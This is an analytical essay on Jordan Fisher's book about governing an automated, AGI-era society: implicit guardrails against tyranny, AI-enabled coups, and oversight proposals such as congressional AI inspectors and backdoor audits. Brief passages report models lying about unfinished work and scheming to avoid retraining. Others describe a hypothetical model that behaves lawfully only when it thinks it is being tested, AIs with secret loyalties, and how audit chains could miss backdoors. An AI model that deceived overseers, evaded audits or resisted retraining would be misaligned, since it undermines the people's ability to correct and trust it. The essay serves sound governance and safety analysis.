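# Jordan Fisher on the questions society must answer before AGI

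## Fisher's three questions and his case for answering them before AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people across most cognitive work. In 2025 Jordan Ezra Fisher, an entrepreneur and AI researcher, argued that societies must decide how to govern themselves alongside AGI before it arrives. He fears that if they wait, ordinary people may no longer have the means to insist on an answer. He set out the argument most fully in *Liberty by Design*, a short book dated 10 May 2025.

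Fisher holds a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of moving liquids and gases. He has also worked in securities regulation and video games, according to DatacenterDynamics' short profile *Jordan Fisher*. He co-founded Standard AI, originally called Standard Cognition, which began in 2017 with technology that let shops operate without checkouts. When the company switched to analysing shoppers' behaviour, he stepped down as chief executive but remained chairman of the board, according to an announcement reproduced in Simplify's *Standard AI*. He also joined Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to lead a team working on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers or users intend. The startup investor Y Combinator introduced him in that role in *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* (2025), a recording of a talk he gave to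 startup founders on 17 June 2025, five weeks after the book came out. It is unclear whether he had already joined Anthropic when he finished writing the book, so it may not be a view from inside the company.

### The three questions

In the web version of *Liberty by Design* Fisher opens with three questions, though he means to pursue only the last of them. (The dated edition goes straight to that one.)

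Fisher first asks whether people can keep control of AIs that are smarter than they are. He says developers do not understand how their systems think and can only partly steer them. He compares today's AIs to an angry house cat, which is safe to live with mainly because it is small.

He then asks whether companies and nations can build AI responsibly, so that only safe systems are built. He calls this the domain of AI policy, meaning the rules and incentives that would push developers towards safety. The obstacle is the race to build the strongest AI, because the winner stands to gain trillions of dollars and perhaps a say over everyone's future. A careful company therefore loses ground to a careless one, and the United States and China face the same pressure. A company can fear the technology and still stay in the race. Fortune (2026), reporting the resignation of an Anthropic researcher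 named Coxon, wrote that a worried developer continues on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly, so it has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

Fisher's last question is how citizens can influence institutions that no longer need people to run them. He calls this the governance of a human-machine society. The question supposes that both of those earlier efforts succeed, so that powerful AI is safe and does what its users want, and that companies and governments use it to replace their staff. In his second chapter, he asks more pointedly which humans the machines would follow if their ethics are "aligned to a human or group of humans", and to whom those humans answer.

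Fisher writes about this question alone partly because many people already work on alignment and AI policy. He urges readers to join them, but he considers the question of what the world should look like afterwards much less explored. He therefore assumes that someone solves alignment, so that he can examine which problems would remain even if the engineers succeeded completely. He calls the assumption optimistic and does not mean it as a forecast, since in the same passage he says that current models frequently lie about work they could not finish and that some have schemed to avoid retraining. The remaining problem is the very old political one of a ruler who answers to nobody, now with a far better tool for ruling.

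Fisher notes in the glossary of *Liberty by Design* that people use "alignment" both for a model that always does good and for one that always does what its user asks, and that these goals conflict. His argument about power depends on obedient models, because a model that reliably did good would refuse an order to rig an election. When he writes of AIs aligned to a particular group of humans, he has chosen the obedient kind. Governments and companies may well pay for that kind, but much of the danger he describes depends on that choice.

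### Why he thinks time is short

Fisher measures AI by its task horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks it can complete. A decade before he wrote, the most advanced AI could do tasks that take a person a glance, such as telling whether a photograph shows a cat, and even this required millions of hand-labelled pictures. ChatGPT could also answer questions that an expert answers without stopping to think. In March 2023, GPT-4 could write small pieces of code that might take a person a few seconds. By May 2025, according to Fisher, AIs routinely completed programming tasks that would take a person half an hour or more, and AI wrote over 80 percent of his code.

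He credits the jump to reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts a task repeatedly and learns from a signal of how well it did. A model learns facts from reading the internet, but practice also gives it tacit knowledge, such as the skill a mechanic gains over years of work and could not fully write down. The trainer does not need to know how to do the task, only how to recognise when the system has done it well.

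Fisher doesn't give a growth rate for the horizon, but his figures imply one. Going from five seconds to thirty minutes is a factor of 360, or between eight and nine doublings, in 26 months. That is one doubling about every three months. At that rate, the horizon would reach an eight-hour working day after four more doublings, in about a year. This estimate depends heavily on the starting point. If GPT-4's tasks were closer to one minute than five seconds, the doubling time would be more than five months, and reaching a full working day would take almost two years. Fisher also gives no success rate, which makes the horizon hard to interpret. A system that finishes nine in ten half-hour jobs is a different tool from one that finishes five. Still, these gaps give little support to a timeline of decades. If the trend holds, AI would go from half-hour tasks to month-long ones in roughly two to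 four years from either starting point.

His next premise is that AI spends very little time near human level in any given skill. In Go, his example, programs played poorly for decades. Then in 2016 AlphaGo, which had practised against itself over millions of games, beat the champion Lee Sedol. By Fisher's reckoning, programs had been roughly equal to human players for less than a year. He argues that the hard part is grasping a field's concepts, which people still do faster, but that once an AI has the concepts, it can practise as millions of copies at thousands of times human speed. A system that performs like a child or an amateur therefore looks decades from mastery when it may be months away. His rule for prediction is to find the fields where AI is a passable beginner today and expect it to beat everyone there within a few years. In 2025 he applied the rule to robotics, medicine, law,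 accounting and project management.

Go is an especially favorable example for the rule, because a game is easy to replay and nobody disputes who won. Progress in chess, the other famous case, was much slower. Programs reached club strength in the late 1960s and master strength in the early 1980s, and Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. Fisher could answer that those programs did not teach themselves, which seems a good answer for any task where a machine can grade its own practice. That includes a lot of programming, but not legal advice or running a department, where it may take years to get the results needed to judge the work. So the premise looks strong for code and weaker for the legal and managerial work that AI would have to take over before a government could run without people.

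Fisher argues that AI's skill at coding will lead to recursive self-improvement. AI is itself software, so once an AI writes software better than any person, its makers will have it write its successor, which will be even better at writing software. Fisher reported in 2025 that many AI companies had made recursive self-improvement a public goal and expected to reach it within two or three years. He does not claim to know how fast the process would run, but he thinks its speed is among the most important facts about the future, because society will have time to put safeguards in place only if the process is slow.

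Fisher's last premise is that money will buy research labour more easily once AI can do the work. Today, a company with a difficult research project runs out of qualified people before it runs out of cash. When AI can do those people's work, the company can pay for more copies of the AI, and Fisher expects trillions of dollars of wealth to turn into research labour "almost instantly".

"Almost instantly" is hard to reconcile with Fisher's own appendix. Copies of an AI run on chips, and in the glossary of *Liberty by Design* he explains that a single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the best ones using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, whose technology others might need decades to reproduce. More money can raise the price of existing chips overnight, but a new chip factory takes far longer to build. The same shortage would slow self-improvement wherever research requires large experiments.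 How much is very hard to say, because better software gets more work out of the same chips, and an AI doing research would be trying to write such software. The shortage would slow the changes Fisher describes but wouldn't alter their direction.

### "One problem at a time"

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher argues against building AGI first, then making it safe, and then finding it a place in society. He says all three stages may now fall within a few years of each other, which would leave no time to finish one before starting the next. He accepts that this order was right fifty years ago, and that even five years ago it was perhaps fair to think only about safety.

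Fisher's further, more original argument is that solving alignment before citizens have a dependable way to hold their leaders to account makes the political problem worse. Those leaders would then have an AI that faithfully carries out their worst ambitions. An unreliable AI is dangerous in other ways, but it would be less useful to them for this purpose.

Meanwhile, the people who might object are losing their leverage. AI researchers can influence the technology while companies need them to build it. Civil servants can stall or speak out while the government still employs them. A vote counts while a government depends on its citizens, and Fisher doubts that anyone could vote out an automated dictatorship. He calls the general point path dependence, meaning that the order of events limits which outcomes remain possible, so an action today is worth more than the same action later.

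Fisher uses Julius Caesar as his example. The Roman Republic gave Caesar legions, and he used them to conquer Gaul, roughly modern France. A general was not supposed to bring his army over the Rubicon, a small river on the border of Italy. In 49 BC Caesar crossed it with his troops and went on to take control of the state. Fisher argues that Rome should have made sure it could govern Caesar before giving him the army, and that a norm against crossing the river, however strong, was no substitute. In his terms the legions were well aligned, and the trouble was that they did what their commander wanted. He does not conclude that Rome should have had no armies, because he also wants the benefits of power. He describes governance as a kind of alignment for leaders and institutions, a way to have them build Rome without conquering it. The example may prove a little more than he needs, since Caesar's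 soldiers were human beings who could have refused to march but did not.

Fisher writes that "there isn't enough time," whether we have two years before AGI or ten. He reasons that people have argued about how to govern humans for thousands of years, through many failed states and wars. Because machines have different incentives and instincts from humans, in his view, we will have to redo much of that learning quickly.

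This is hard to reconcile with his reply to the one-at-a-time view. There he grants that the stages could safely come in sequence if enough years separated them, but here he says timing hardly matters. He also tells readers that a proposal that is bad today may be good tomorrow, and he asks anyone who dislikes a proposal to say openly whether they simply expect AI to arrive later than he does. The best way to reconcile these passages is probably to split his claim in two. People should start thinking and arguing now, whether AI is two years away or ten, because debate takes few resources but a long time. However, which powers to create or restrict now depends heavily on when AI will arrive.

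### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, accepts that AI matters enormously but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Fisher about when to act. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, an interview write-up, he says, "You can't govern the technology until you have a better sense of that," referring to the technology's shape, its economics and how people will use it. Rules made too early could address the wrong problem, put the wrong institutions in charge and use the wrong tools, such as limits on the computing power behind a model when the proper target is the company. They could also hinder remedies that society will want later, such as open-source alternatives.

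In Ball's example, rogue AI is the wrong problem and the concentration of power is the real one that regulators might miss, so he and Fisher may be worried about much the same thing. Ball also argues from path dependence, since an early mistake closes off later options just as surely as a late start does. Fisher's Caesar example shows the danger of creating a power before creating the check on it. Ball would in effect reply that a future Caesar could also take control of a badly designed check.

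Whether Fisher or Ball is right depends largely on whether a clear warning arrives while there is still time to use it. Fisher says anyone who waits for a clearer signal will be too late. Ball's own record is mild evidence against this. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI, in 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025 after new reasoning models impressed him. He noticed the signal and changed his mind in about a year. But one analyst can change his mind much faster than a legislature can redesign the oversight of an army or a civil service, which is the scale of change Fisher is asking for.

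Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded part of Ball's case. He writes that even people willing to act had difficulty designing the right policies while AI's radical effects had yet to appear. Many safety advocates, including Anthropic, therefore concentrated on measures that keep options open, prepare for a fast reaction later or help the public see what is happening. This approach is sensible under uncertainty, but it only partly suits Fisher's problem, because preparing to react quickly assumes that somebody will still be able to react.

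*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that we cannot always leave hard problems, such as designing institutions, for wiser AIs to solve later. It sees a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade and argues that some of the resulting challenges need preparation now, beyond the work of aligning the systems. Fisher gives a good example in *Rapid fire governance*, a chapter he also posted separately. He argues that people cannot use an AI they do not trust to find out whether AIs are trustworthy. Humans therefore have to build the first trusted system themselves, through a process they can inspect, and they lose the chance to do so once AIs build all other AIs. Few of his arguments for acting early have such a definite deadline, and this one does not depend on predicting what AI will do to the economy. Most of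 Ball's objection does not apply to it either, since inspecting how companies build their systems commits a government to fairly little.

### If nobody solves alignment

All of this assumes that alignment succeeds, and people close to the problem doubt it will in time. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit research organisation, said when they announced it that alignment is not on track. They think superintelligence, which Fisher uses to mean machines better than all humans at every cognitive task, may arrive in the next few years. They also think the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to show, before anyone trains such a system, that things will go well. A new organisation has some reason to emphasise the problem it hopes to solve. But Fortune reported that when Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, two current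 employees publicly confirmed some of what he had said, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science.

If alignment fails outright, Fisher's question about leaders may never come up, because no leader would be in command. Partial success seems more awkward for him, because an AI could obey well enough to help someone seize power but not well enough for anyone to keep control of it afterwards. Checks on leaders would not be enough in that case, but they would still be worth having, because a leader who must explain himself to a legislature is less free to hand a ministry over to a system nobody understands.

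The order of events is also less simple than the Caesar story suggests. Taken literally, Fisher's warning implies that progress on alignment is unwelcome until governance catches up. Yet he asks for more people to work on alignment, and given the alternative he is surely right. Slowing the growth of AI's abilities would ease this tension, but he is wary of that too. In *Liberty by Design* he writes that a country which only regulates and slows down will cede the race to China. The remaining option is to make governance move faster. By his own account, the American founders needed years of argument and a war to design their system of government, and the argument is still going on.

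## What restrains power today and what automation would remove

Fisher's fear of automated government depends on his account of why governments behave tolerably well now. He attributes this partly to constitutions, courts and legislative oversight, which are explicit checks set out in texts that a citizen or judge can cite. In the third chapter of *Liberty by Design*, he argues that these checks restrain governments less than people suppose. Much of the remaining restraint comes from implicit guardrails, which are unwritten and exist because institutions need people, who can refuse to cooperate, leak information or quit.

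Fisher uses a thought experiment to separate a constitution from people's willingness to uphold it. If a country suspended its constitution tomorrow, he thinks most people would keep holding each other to the old rules and work to restore them. If an illiberal society copied a good constitution, he thinks it would probably fail anyway, because judges would take bribes and neighbours would let them.

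### The guardrails

Fisher lists about thirty guardrails, several of which concern information. An engineer who leaves a large company takes her knowledge with her and may start a competitor, which spreads power through the economy. She also takes her opinion of her colleagues, and most industries are small enough for gossip to travel, so people behave well partly to protect their reputations. An employee who sees a crime can tell a reporter, and Fisher thinks many leaders obey the law because they fear being exposed this way. In a fully automated company, the AI workers may never leave, and outsiders may be unable to see what they do.

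Other guardrails come from the need for labour. Hard projects require talented people, who can choose their employer, and Fisher believes this gives decent causes an advantage. People who have already joined can quit, or stay and refuse a particular order. Soldiers matter most because a coup needs them. Fisher says they will rarely fire on civilians, especially their own, partly because they want to act in a way their families could be proud of.

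Fisher's example of a single refusal is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer he credits with declining to launch nuclear weapons in 1983. In fact, nobody had ordered Petrov to launch anything. He was monitoring a warning system that reported incoming American missiles, and he told his superiors it was a false alarm. The case still supports Fisher's wider point, because Petrov used his own judgement when the system was wrong.

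A would-be tyrant also has to settle for less capable followers, because he needs loyalty and the most capable people often refuse to serve him. AI would give him capable help without that trade-off. It would also analyse private communications for him, which governments have been able to record for decades but have never had enough staff to go through in full.

Explicit checks often depend on these guardrails. Legislators set speed limits when enforcing them required a police officer at the roadside. Cameras now issue many of the tickets, but the limits haven't changed. An oversight committee learns of wrongdoing because somebody goes around the chain of command to report it. A four-year presidential term limits the damage a president can do only if four years is a short time, and Fisher calculates that if AI made society move ten times faster, one term would be equivalent to forty years.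 This dependence is probably the most useful idea in the chapter, because it means a law can stop working even if its text doesn't change.

Fisher says less about the harm that human discretion does. A police officer who is free to overlook trivial offences can also overlook a serious one committed by a friend. Automation would remove this favouritism too, which would be a benefit.

### How much protection refusal gives

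Fisher gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose an unlawful order needs 50 people to carry it out, each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal stops it. The chance that everyone complies is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If automation reduces the number of people to two, and each is still as likely to refuse, that chance rises to about 90%.

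The assumption of independence is unrealistic and overstates the protection that the guardrail provides. People in one unit hear the same briefing and watch what the others do. Suppose the average refusal rate is still 5%, but nine orders in ten look legitimate enough that nobody refuses, while the tenth is so shocking that each person refuses half the time. Fifty people would then carry out the order 90% of the time and two people about 92% of the time, so the other 48 add almost no protection. A leader can also choose people who rarely refuse. If refusals are independent again and each person refuses only 1% of the time, all fifty will comply about 61% of the time.

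One refusal usually doesn't stop an order either. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion ordered nearly 500 men to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish town, and offered to excuse any who felt unable to do it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen accepted at once. The battalion killed some 1,500 people that day. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army sent them under other officers. Refusal sometimes works. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were supposed to support soon collapsed.

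In reply to such cases, Fisher grants that many abuses occur in war, but asks how many more there would be if soldiers obeyed perfectly and their general knew that none of them would ever object or tell anyone. That seems right as far as it goes, because a restraint that often fails may still prevent many abuses. But the history lowers the estimate of how much protection automation would remove, because refusal seems to protect people mainly when many waver together or when the leader has no willing replacements.

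### "A simple path to tyranny"

Fisher's fourth chapter turns the loss of these guardrails into an argument about dictatorship. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A leader who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them will refuse, leak or leave.
2. Leaders also have a selfish reason to leave a free society alone, because its economy gives the powerful a better life than a dictatorship would.
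3. Competition pushes companies and governments to automate, even if their leaders have no wish for more power.
4. Full automation removes the need for cooperation, and makes it cheap to spy on and prosecute millions of people.
5. One person could own a fully automated economy and be richer than in any free society, so the selfish reason now favours seizing power.
6. Conflicts between automated states go to whoever has more computing power. A dictatorship can devote all of its computing power to one purpose, so free societies must centralise theirs to keep up.
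7. Today's explicit checks cannot restrain a leader who controls that centralised power.

Therefore, unless societies build new checks first, dictatorship becomes the default outcome.

Fisher's claims about cooperation and competition are the strongest, and his claim about wealth is weaker. He notes that rich Americans already live better than Kim Jong Un, without the fear of assassination. They would live better still in a free society made far richer by AI, and a second trillion dollars seems a poor reason to risk one's life in a coup. But some people want power for its own sake, and others might seize it because they fear a rival will. The argument can hold without the claim about wealth, but it then predicts that some leaders will try to seize power, rather than that self-interest will push all of them the same way.

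Fisher takes the point about computing power too far when he applies it to small states. He calculates that North Korea could generate 3,800 gigawatts, three times his figure for the United States, by covering the whole country with solar panels. But this would take more than ten times as many panels as the world had installed by the end of 2024, and most of the land is mountainous. North Korea would also still need chips that it cannot make. The claim is more plausible for a large industrial state such as China.

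Centralising power for defence does not have to be permanent. Britain's government directed labour, food and industry during the Second World War and put off a general election until 1945, when voters removed it. Fisher could answer that the government still needed those voters to work and fight, and that automation would change this.

Fisher also moves between concluding that the risk of dictatorship "rises substantially" and concluding that dictatorship becomes the default. His argument supports the first conclusion well. The second requires nearly every premise to hold at once, including the claim that courts, legislatures and elections will fail before anyone repairs them.

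### "The Prompt of Power"

Fisher follows the argument with a short story, told from inside an AI company, that he calls one of a million possible futures. The company has mostly solved alignment, and its AI is improving itself. Managers fear that researchers will sell its breakthroughs, so they let each person see only a small part of the work. The government becomes the main customer. When a general complains that the AI keeps refusing orders as unethical, the few people who can retrain it remove its ethical limits but keep it obedient, and nobody else at the company notices.

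In the scenario, the AI runs in government data centres that its makers cannot see into. Public services improve and taxes fall. The government uses the AI to manufacture scandals around the heads of AI companies, then takes control of the companies on the grounds of protecting the public. Cures for cancer and heart disease arrive, and dissenters disappear. A few people ask about oversight, but they are told that eggs are now almost free.

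The story shows how each early step could have an ordinary justification, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping soldiers alive, so that people give up the guardrails before anyone has to attack them. It is not evidence, and Fisher does not claim that it is.

### Concentration without a coup

In Fisher's story somebody eventually seizes power. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks power may become concentrated without a seizure. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she agrees with Fisher that needing many willing people limits what a small group can do, and that AI could remove this limit. But in the scenario she imagines, the United States still holds elections, and biased AI systems help parties choose candidates who suit the big technology companies. The candidates compete over handouts, since nobody has a job, while a few oligarchs decide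 foreign policy and investment. Governments might also stop caring what citizens think once their revenue comes from the AI sector instead of from taxes on wages, as has happened in some autocracies that live on oil revenue.

This is a harder problem for Fisher's guardrails than a coup, because nobody receives an order shocking enough to refuse. Hadshar acknowledges that almost everyone would lose from such an arrangement and so has a reason to stop it. But she argues that people may not notice in time, that wars or unemployment may distract them, and that enormous returns on capital could buy off many of those with the influence to resist.

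In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explains why elites might stop sharing power. European elites made democratic concessions in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots and strikes threatened their safety and their factories. They also had an interest in schools and public health because they needed capable workers. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, but an owner with AI and robots might not need anyone. In Carvalho's example, a family converts its car factory to make robots that farm its land and run its household. It no longer buys or sells anything, so the state has no transactions to tax, and the family has no material interest in paying for anyone else's basic income.

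Carvalho's essay describes a mechanism but does not estimate how likely it is. He calls the scenario a tail risk (an unlikely but extreme outcome), whereas Fisher calls something similar the default. Carvalho's version also requires both AI that can think and robots that can do physical work. Until such robots exist, people who grow food and repair power lines would keep some leverage, even if office workers had lost theirs.

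Two other papers from 2025 discuss dangers related to those Fisher describes. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines deliberate seizures of power. It considers AI that openly obeys a head of state, and also AI with secret loyalties, which a developer trains to serve him while it appears to serve its users. A government could automate its army with every legal safeguard in place and still hand control of it to a company executive. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to take part. As AI replaces that participation, they could drift away from human interests without anyone planning it, and perhaps without anyone remaining in charge. If the paper is right, better checks on leaders would address only part of the danger.

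### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher notes that American soldiers and federal employees have a duty to refuse unconstitutional orders, and he wants any AI the government uses to have the same duty. This could work better than relying on human conscience, because copies of one model can be more consistent than any human army has been. They have had the same training and tend to give the same answer, so a model that reliably refuses an unlawful order refuses it everywhere it is used.

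The same uniformity makes the protection easy to remove. A handful of engineers can retrain a model, as they do in Fisher's story, far faster than a leader could retrain a thousand colonels. The protection then depends on who has access to the training process and whether anyone else would notice a change.

Refusal also depends on what the AI believes. In a later story in the book, a president asks the FBI's AI to investigate his opponents, and it tells him this would be illegal. He then claims one of them is a terrorist, while AIs in friendly countries fabricate the evidence, and the FBI's AI agrees to investigate. A human agent might fall for the same trick, but may also have met the president or may hear from a colleague that the file looks odd.

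### Google's air-gapped AI

In 2025, Fisher believed that governments were already moving such systems out of sight. Google had historically declined to help the US military, he writes, but that April it announced that it would supply its best AI for Top Secret work in data centres controlled by the executive branch. These would be air-gapped, meaning disconnected from outside networks. He concludes that neither Congress nor the AI's makers would have "any ability to even know" about unconstitutional use.

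The announcement was real, but it was more a general offer to customers than a particular government operation. Google said it would make its Gemini models available on air-gapped equipment that the US government had authorised for Secret and Top Secret work. Fisher's history is less accurate. Google had worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, but decided not to renew the contract after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. The protest is a good example of an implicit guardrail, and the later Gemini offer suggests that such guardrails may not last.

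Fisher's conclusion about secrecy is partly right. An air gap can stop a supplier from watching how a customer uses its model, but it doesn't stop Congress, which already oversees classified programmes through briefings, inspectors general and demands for records. Those channels rely on officials who keep honest records and sometimes disclose what they know, so his claim would become more accurate as agencies automated the offices that work with the model.

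### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a supplier, Anthropic, did refuse the US government. Anthropic has employed Fisher, though he had finished the book well before the dispute began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the chronology from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pentagon head Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and on 26 February it refused. By 6 March the department had declared Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

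The refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon's classified work. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the department was about to finish moving that work off Anthropic's models and had begun to deploy other advanced models tuned for military use. One person's refusal can block an order that needs fifty people to carry it out, but a government needs only one willing supplier. If four companies could do the work and each had an independent, even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only about 6% of the time.

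Anthropic did cause the department some difficulty, because it had to spend months replacing a system it was already using. The disagreement also became public, which never happens in Fisher's story, and reached the courts. In August a federal judge in California called the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. In the majority's view, the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

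The case is an imperfect test of Fisher's argument, because the Pentagon demanded lawful uses, not help with a crime. One can also reasonably object to letting a private company decide what an elected government's army may lawfully do, and Fisher wants neither unaccountable executives nor unaccountable presidents in charge. Still, the majority's reasoning should worry him, because he wants government AI that can refuse, and the court accepted that a supplier's power to make its AI refuse can count as a security risk. The ruling gives companies that want military contracts a reason to sell more obedient AI.

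The ruling may not last. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026) therefore expects its full bench to rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

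## Fisher's proposals for checks on an automated government

An AI that refuses unlawful orders protects people only until someone retrains or replaces it. Fisher therefore wants other institutions to have powerful AI too, so they can monitor how the executive uses its own. In the sixth chapter of *Liberty by Design*, he argues that new laws alone would fail because somebody has to notice when the executive breaks them. The executive already has far more staff than Congress, and AI would greatly widen the gap. A few hundred legislators and their aides could not follow the work of millions of fast, expert AIs, let alone judge whether it was legal.

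Fisher offers the chapter as a list of ideas for debate and warns that some are bad. The table lists the ideas that would check the government most directly, with details from a story in his seventh chapter.

| Check | Who runs it | What it examines | What it can stop | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI inspectors for Congress | Congress, after both branches vet the AI | Everything the executive's AI reads, writes and reasons | Congress can cut off payments for the executive's computing power | A subcommittee of senators reviews what the AI flags |
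| Approval of government AI | Congress | Training data and methods | The government's use of an unapproved model | Congress approves or rejects each model |
| Cross-checks | AIs from several developers | One another's training | Nothing directly | Fisher does not say |
| AI-assisted courts | The judiciary | Evidence from both sides | A prosecution | A human judge reviews critical cases |
| Computing power for citizens | Individuals and groups | Public records and open-source AI | Nothing directly | Citizens publish what they find, and vote |

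### AI for Congress

Fisher wants every member of Congress to have AI as strong as the executive's best, and Congress as a whole to have as much computing power as the executive. His model is the inspectors general, officials whom Congress placed inside federal agencies in 1978 to report wrongdoing. Congress had no way to hire and manage them itself, so it left that to the executive branch, which they inspect. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them in one night. Fisher argues that AI inspectors would need little management and could grow in number as the executive's AI did.

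If they found a violation, Congress could stop paying for the executive's computing power. Fisher wants this to happen quickly, since a month's delay might allow as much abuse as several years would today. A government that rents its computing power could lose it in a day, but one that owns its data centres could keep running the chips it has already bought. The president could also veto the cutoff, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress has to pass a law to overrule the executive and cannot do so by a vote of one chamber. Congress could get around this by funding the executive's AI for a few weeks at a time, so the money would run out unless it approved more.

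Fisher says humans would stay in charge, but they would see only what the AI showed them. Suppose AI replaces the roughly three million federal workers Fisher counts and takes 100 reviewable actions a day for each one. If Congress's AI flagged one action in 100,000, senators would receive 3,000 flags a day. Someone would have to pick the few they read, and that choice could matter more than the senators' votes. A permanent human staff of several hundred could probably do this, but Fisher doesn't propose one.

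### Auditing the AI itself

A supplier could hide a backdoor in a model, so Fisher wants the government to inspect how companies train any AI it buys. AI would do the auditing, because it could work continuously without slowing the companies down. To protect trade secrets, it would delete what it had learned whenever it found nothing wrong. But deletion would also destroy the evidence a later investigator would need to find anything the auditor missed. Encrypted records that only a court could open would avoid this problem and keep most of the secrecy.

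Each trusted AI would help audit the next, in a chain Fisher calls a trust relay. One bad link could corrupt every later one, so he wants several chains, run by separate developers, whose AIs audit one another. If three auditors each missed one backdoor in ten and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same one only once in a thousand. But AI companies train on much of the same text and borrow each other's methods. If a shared blind spot made all three auditors miss a backdoor just 2% of the time, the combined failure rate would be about twenty times higher.

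In the worst case, Congress and the executive depend on the same supplier, and a backdoor in its AI could enable an abuse and hide it from the inspectors. Fisher's own rules make this more likely, because he wants the executive's AI to be at least as good as any in the world and Congress's to be equally good. Whenever one company had a clear lead, both branches would have to buy from it. Congress would probably be safer with a slightly weaker model from a different company.

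### "Superchecks and superbalances"

In his seventh chapter, Fisher argues that a society should assume its voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should design all these checks so that its democracy survives him. He illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which Congress has already passed five laws based on his proposals.

The president in the story has tricked the FBI's AI into investigating a rival. Congress's AI flags his request as unusual but legal, and a subcommittee approves about $10,000 of computing power to look into it. The FBI's AI finds evidence of bribery that North Korea's AI has fabricated, and a court hears the case within minutes. The rival's AI lawyer then finds that the actions of the companies accused of bribing her do not match the recorded inputs to their AIs, which suggests that an outsider has interfered. North Korea warns the president to back off.

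He decides he needs a more obedient AI. Congress must approve any new model, and one way to win approval is to make it fully open-source, so that Congress can repeat the training itself. North Korea builds such a model, which obeys the Constitution only while it believes someone is testing it. North Korea then launches a cyberattack on the United States, and Congress moves computing power from oversight to defence, leaving too little for a proper audit. Each citizen's guaranteed share of computing power saves the country. A million people pool theirs, find the hidden behaviour and publish it, and other Americans ask their own AIs to check the result.

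The equal budget for Congress thus fails in the first emergency, and people outside the government have to make up for it. This is a good argument for checks that no branch of government controls, but it gives less reason to trust the checks inside government. The citizens could help only because the president had chosen an open-source model.

The story is also too easy a test, because both parties hate this president. Would-be tyrants often have plenty of support. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and wrote a new constitution without needing opposition votes. An American president whose party controlled Congress could rely on the subcommittee to ignore the flags. To meet Fisher's standard, the minority party would need some power of its own, as in Germany, where a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force an inquiry.

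### Computing power for citizens

Fisher calls the citizens' share a "computational birthright". He argues that people are born with brains of roughly similar power, so once machines make those brains obsolete, everyone should have a fair share of machine intelligence instead. People could not permanently give their share away, just as they cannot sell themselves into slavery. He prefers this to a guaranteed income because he is unsure what money will be worth and whether people who depend on such an income will find their lives meaningful.

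People would use their share to run open-source AI. It would be weaker than the government's AI but good enough to read speeches, court rulings and company disclosures for them. Fisher also expects mass unemployment to give citizens time for politics. He wants many more citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people debate a policy and make recommendations. AI would handle the logistics.

The birthright would be expensive, since giving each American one AI chip would take about 340 million chips. If the government ran the data centres, a tyrant could switch off citizens' computing power just when they needed it, so the plan would need either many independent hosts or machines that people kept at home.

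### Racing China while building the checks

Fisher argues in his eighth chapter that the United States must automate its government and military to keep pace with China, while strengthening oversight and continuing to look for ways to de-escalate. He treats a pause in AI development as a good-faith proposal but thinks it would probably fail. China was only months behind when he wrote, and chips keep getting cheaper, so small groups could eventually build AGI in secret unless governments monitored even private computers. He also thinks AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, because the sand used to make chips is more plentiful than uranium and because AGI is very useful to chief executives in a way that bombs are not.

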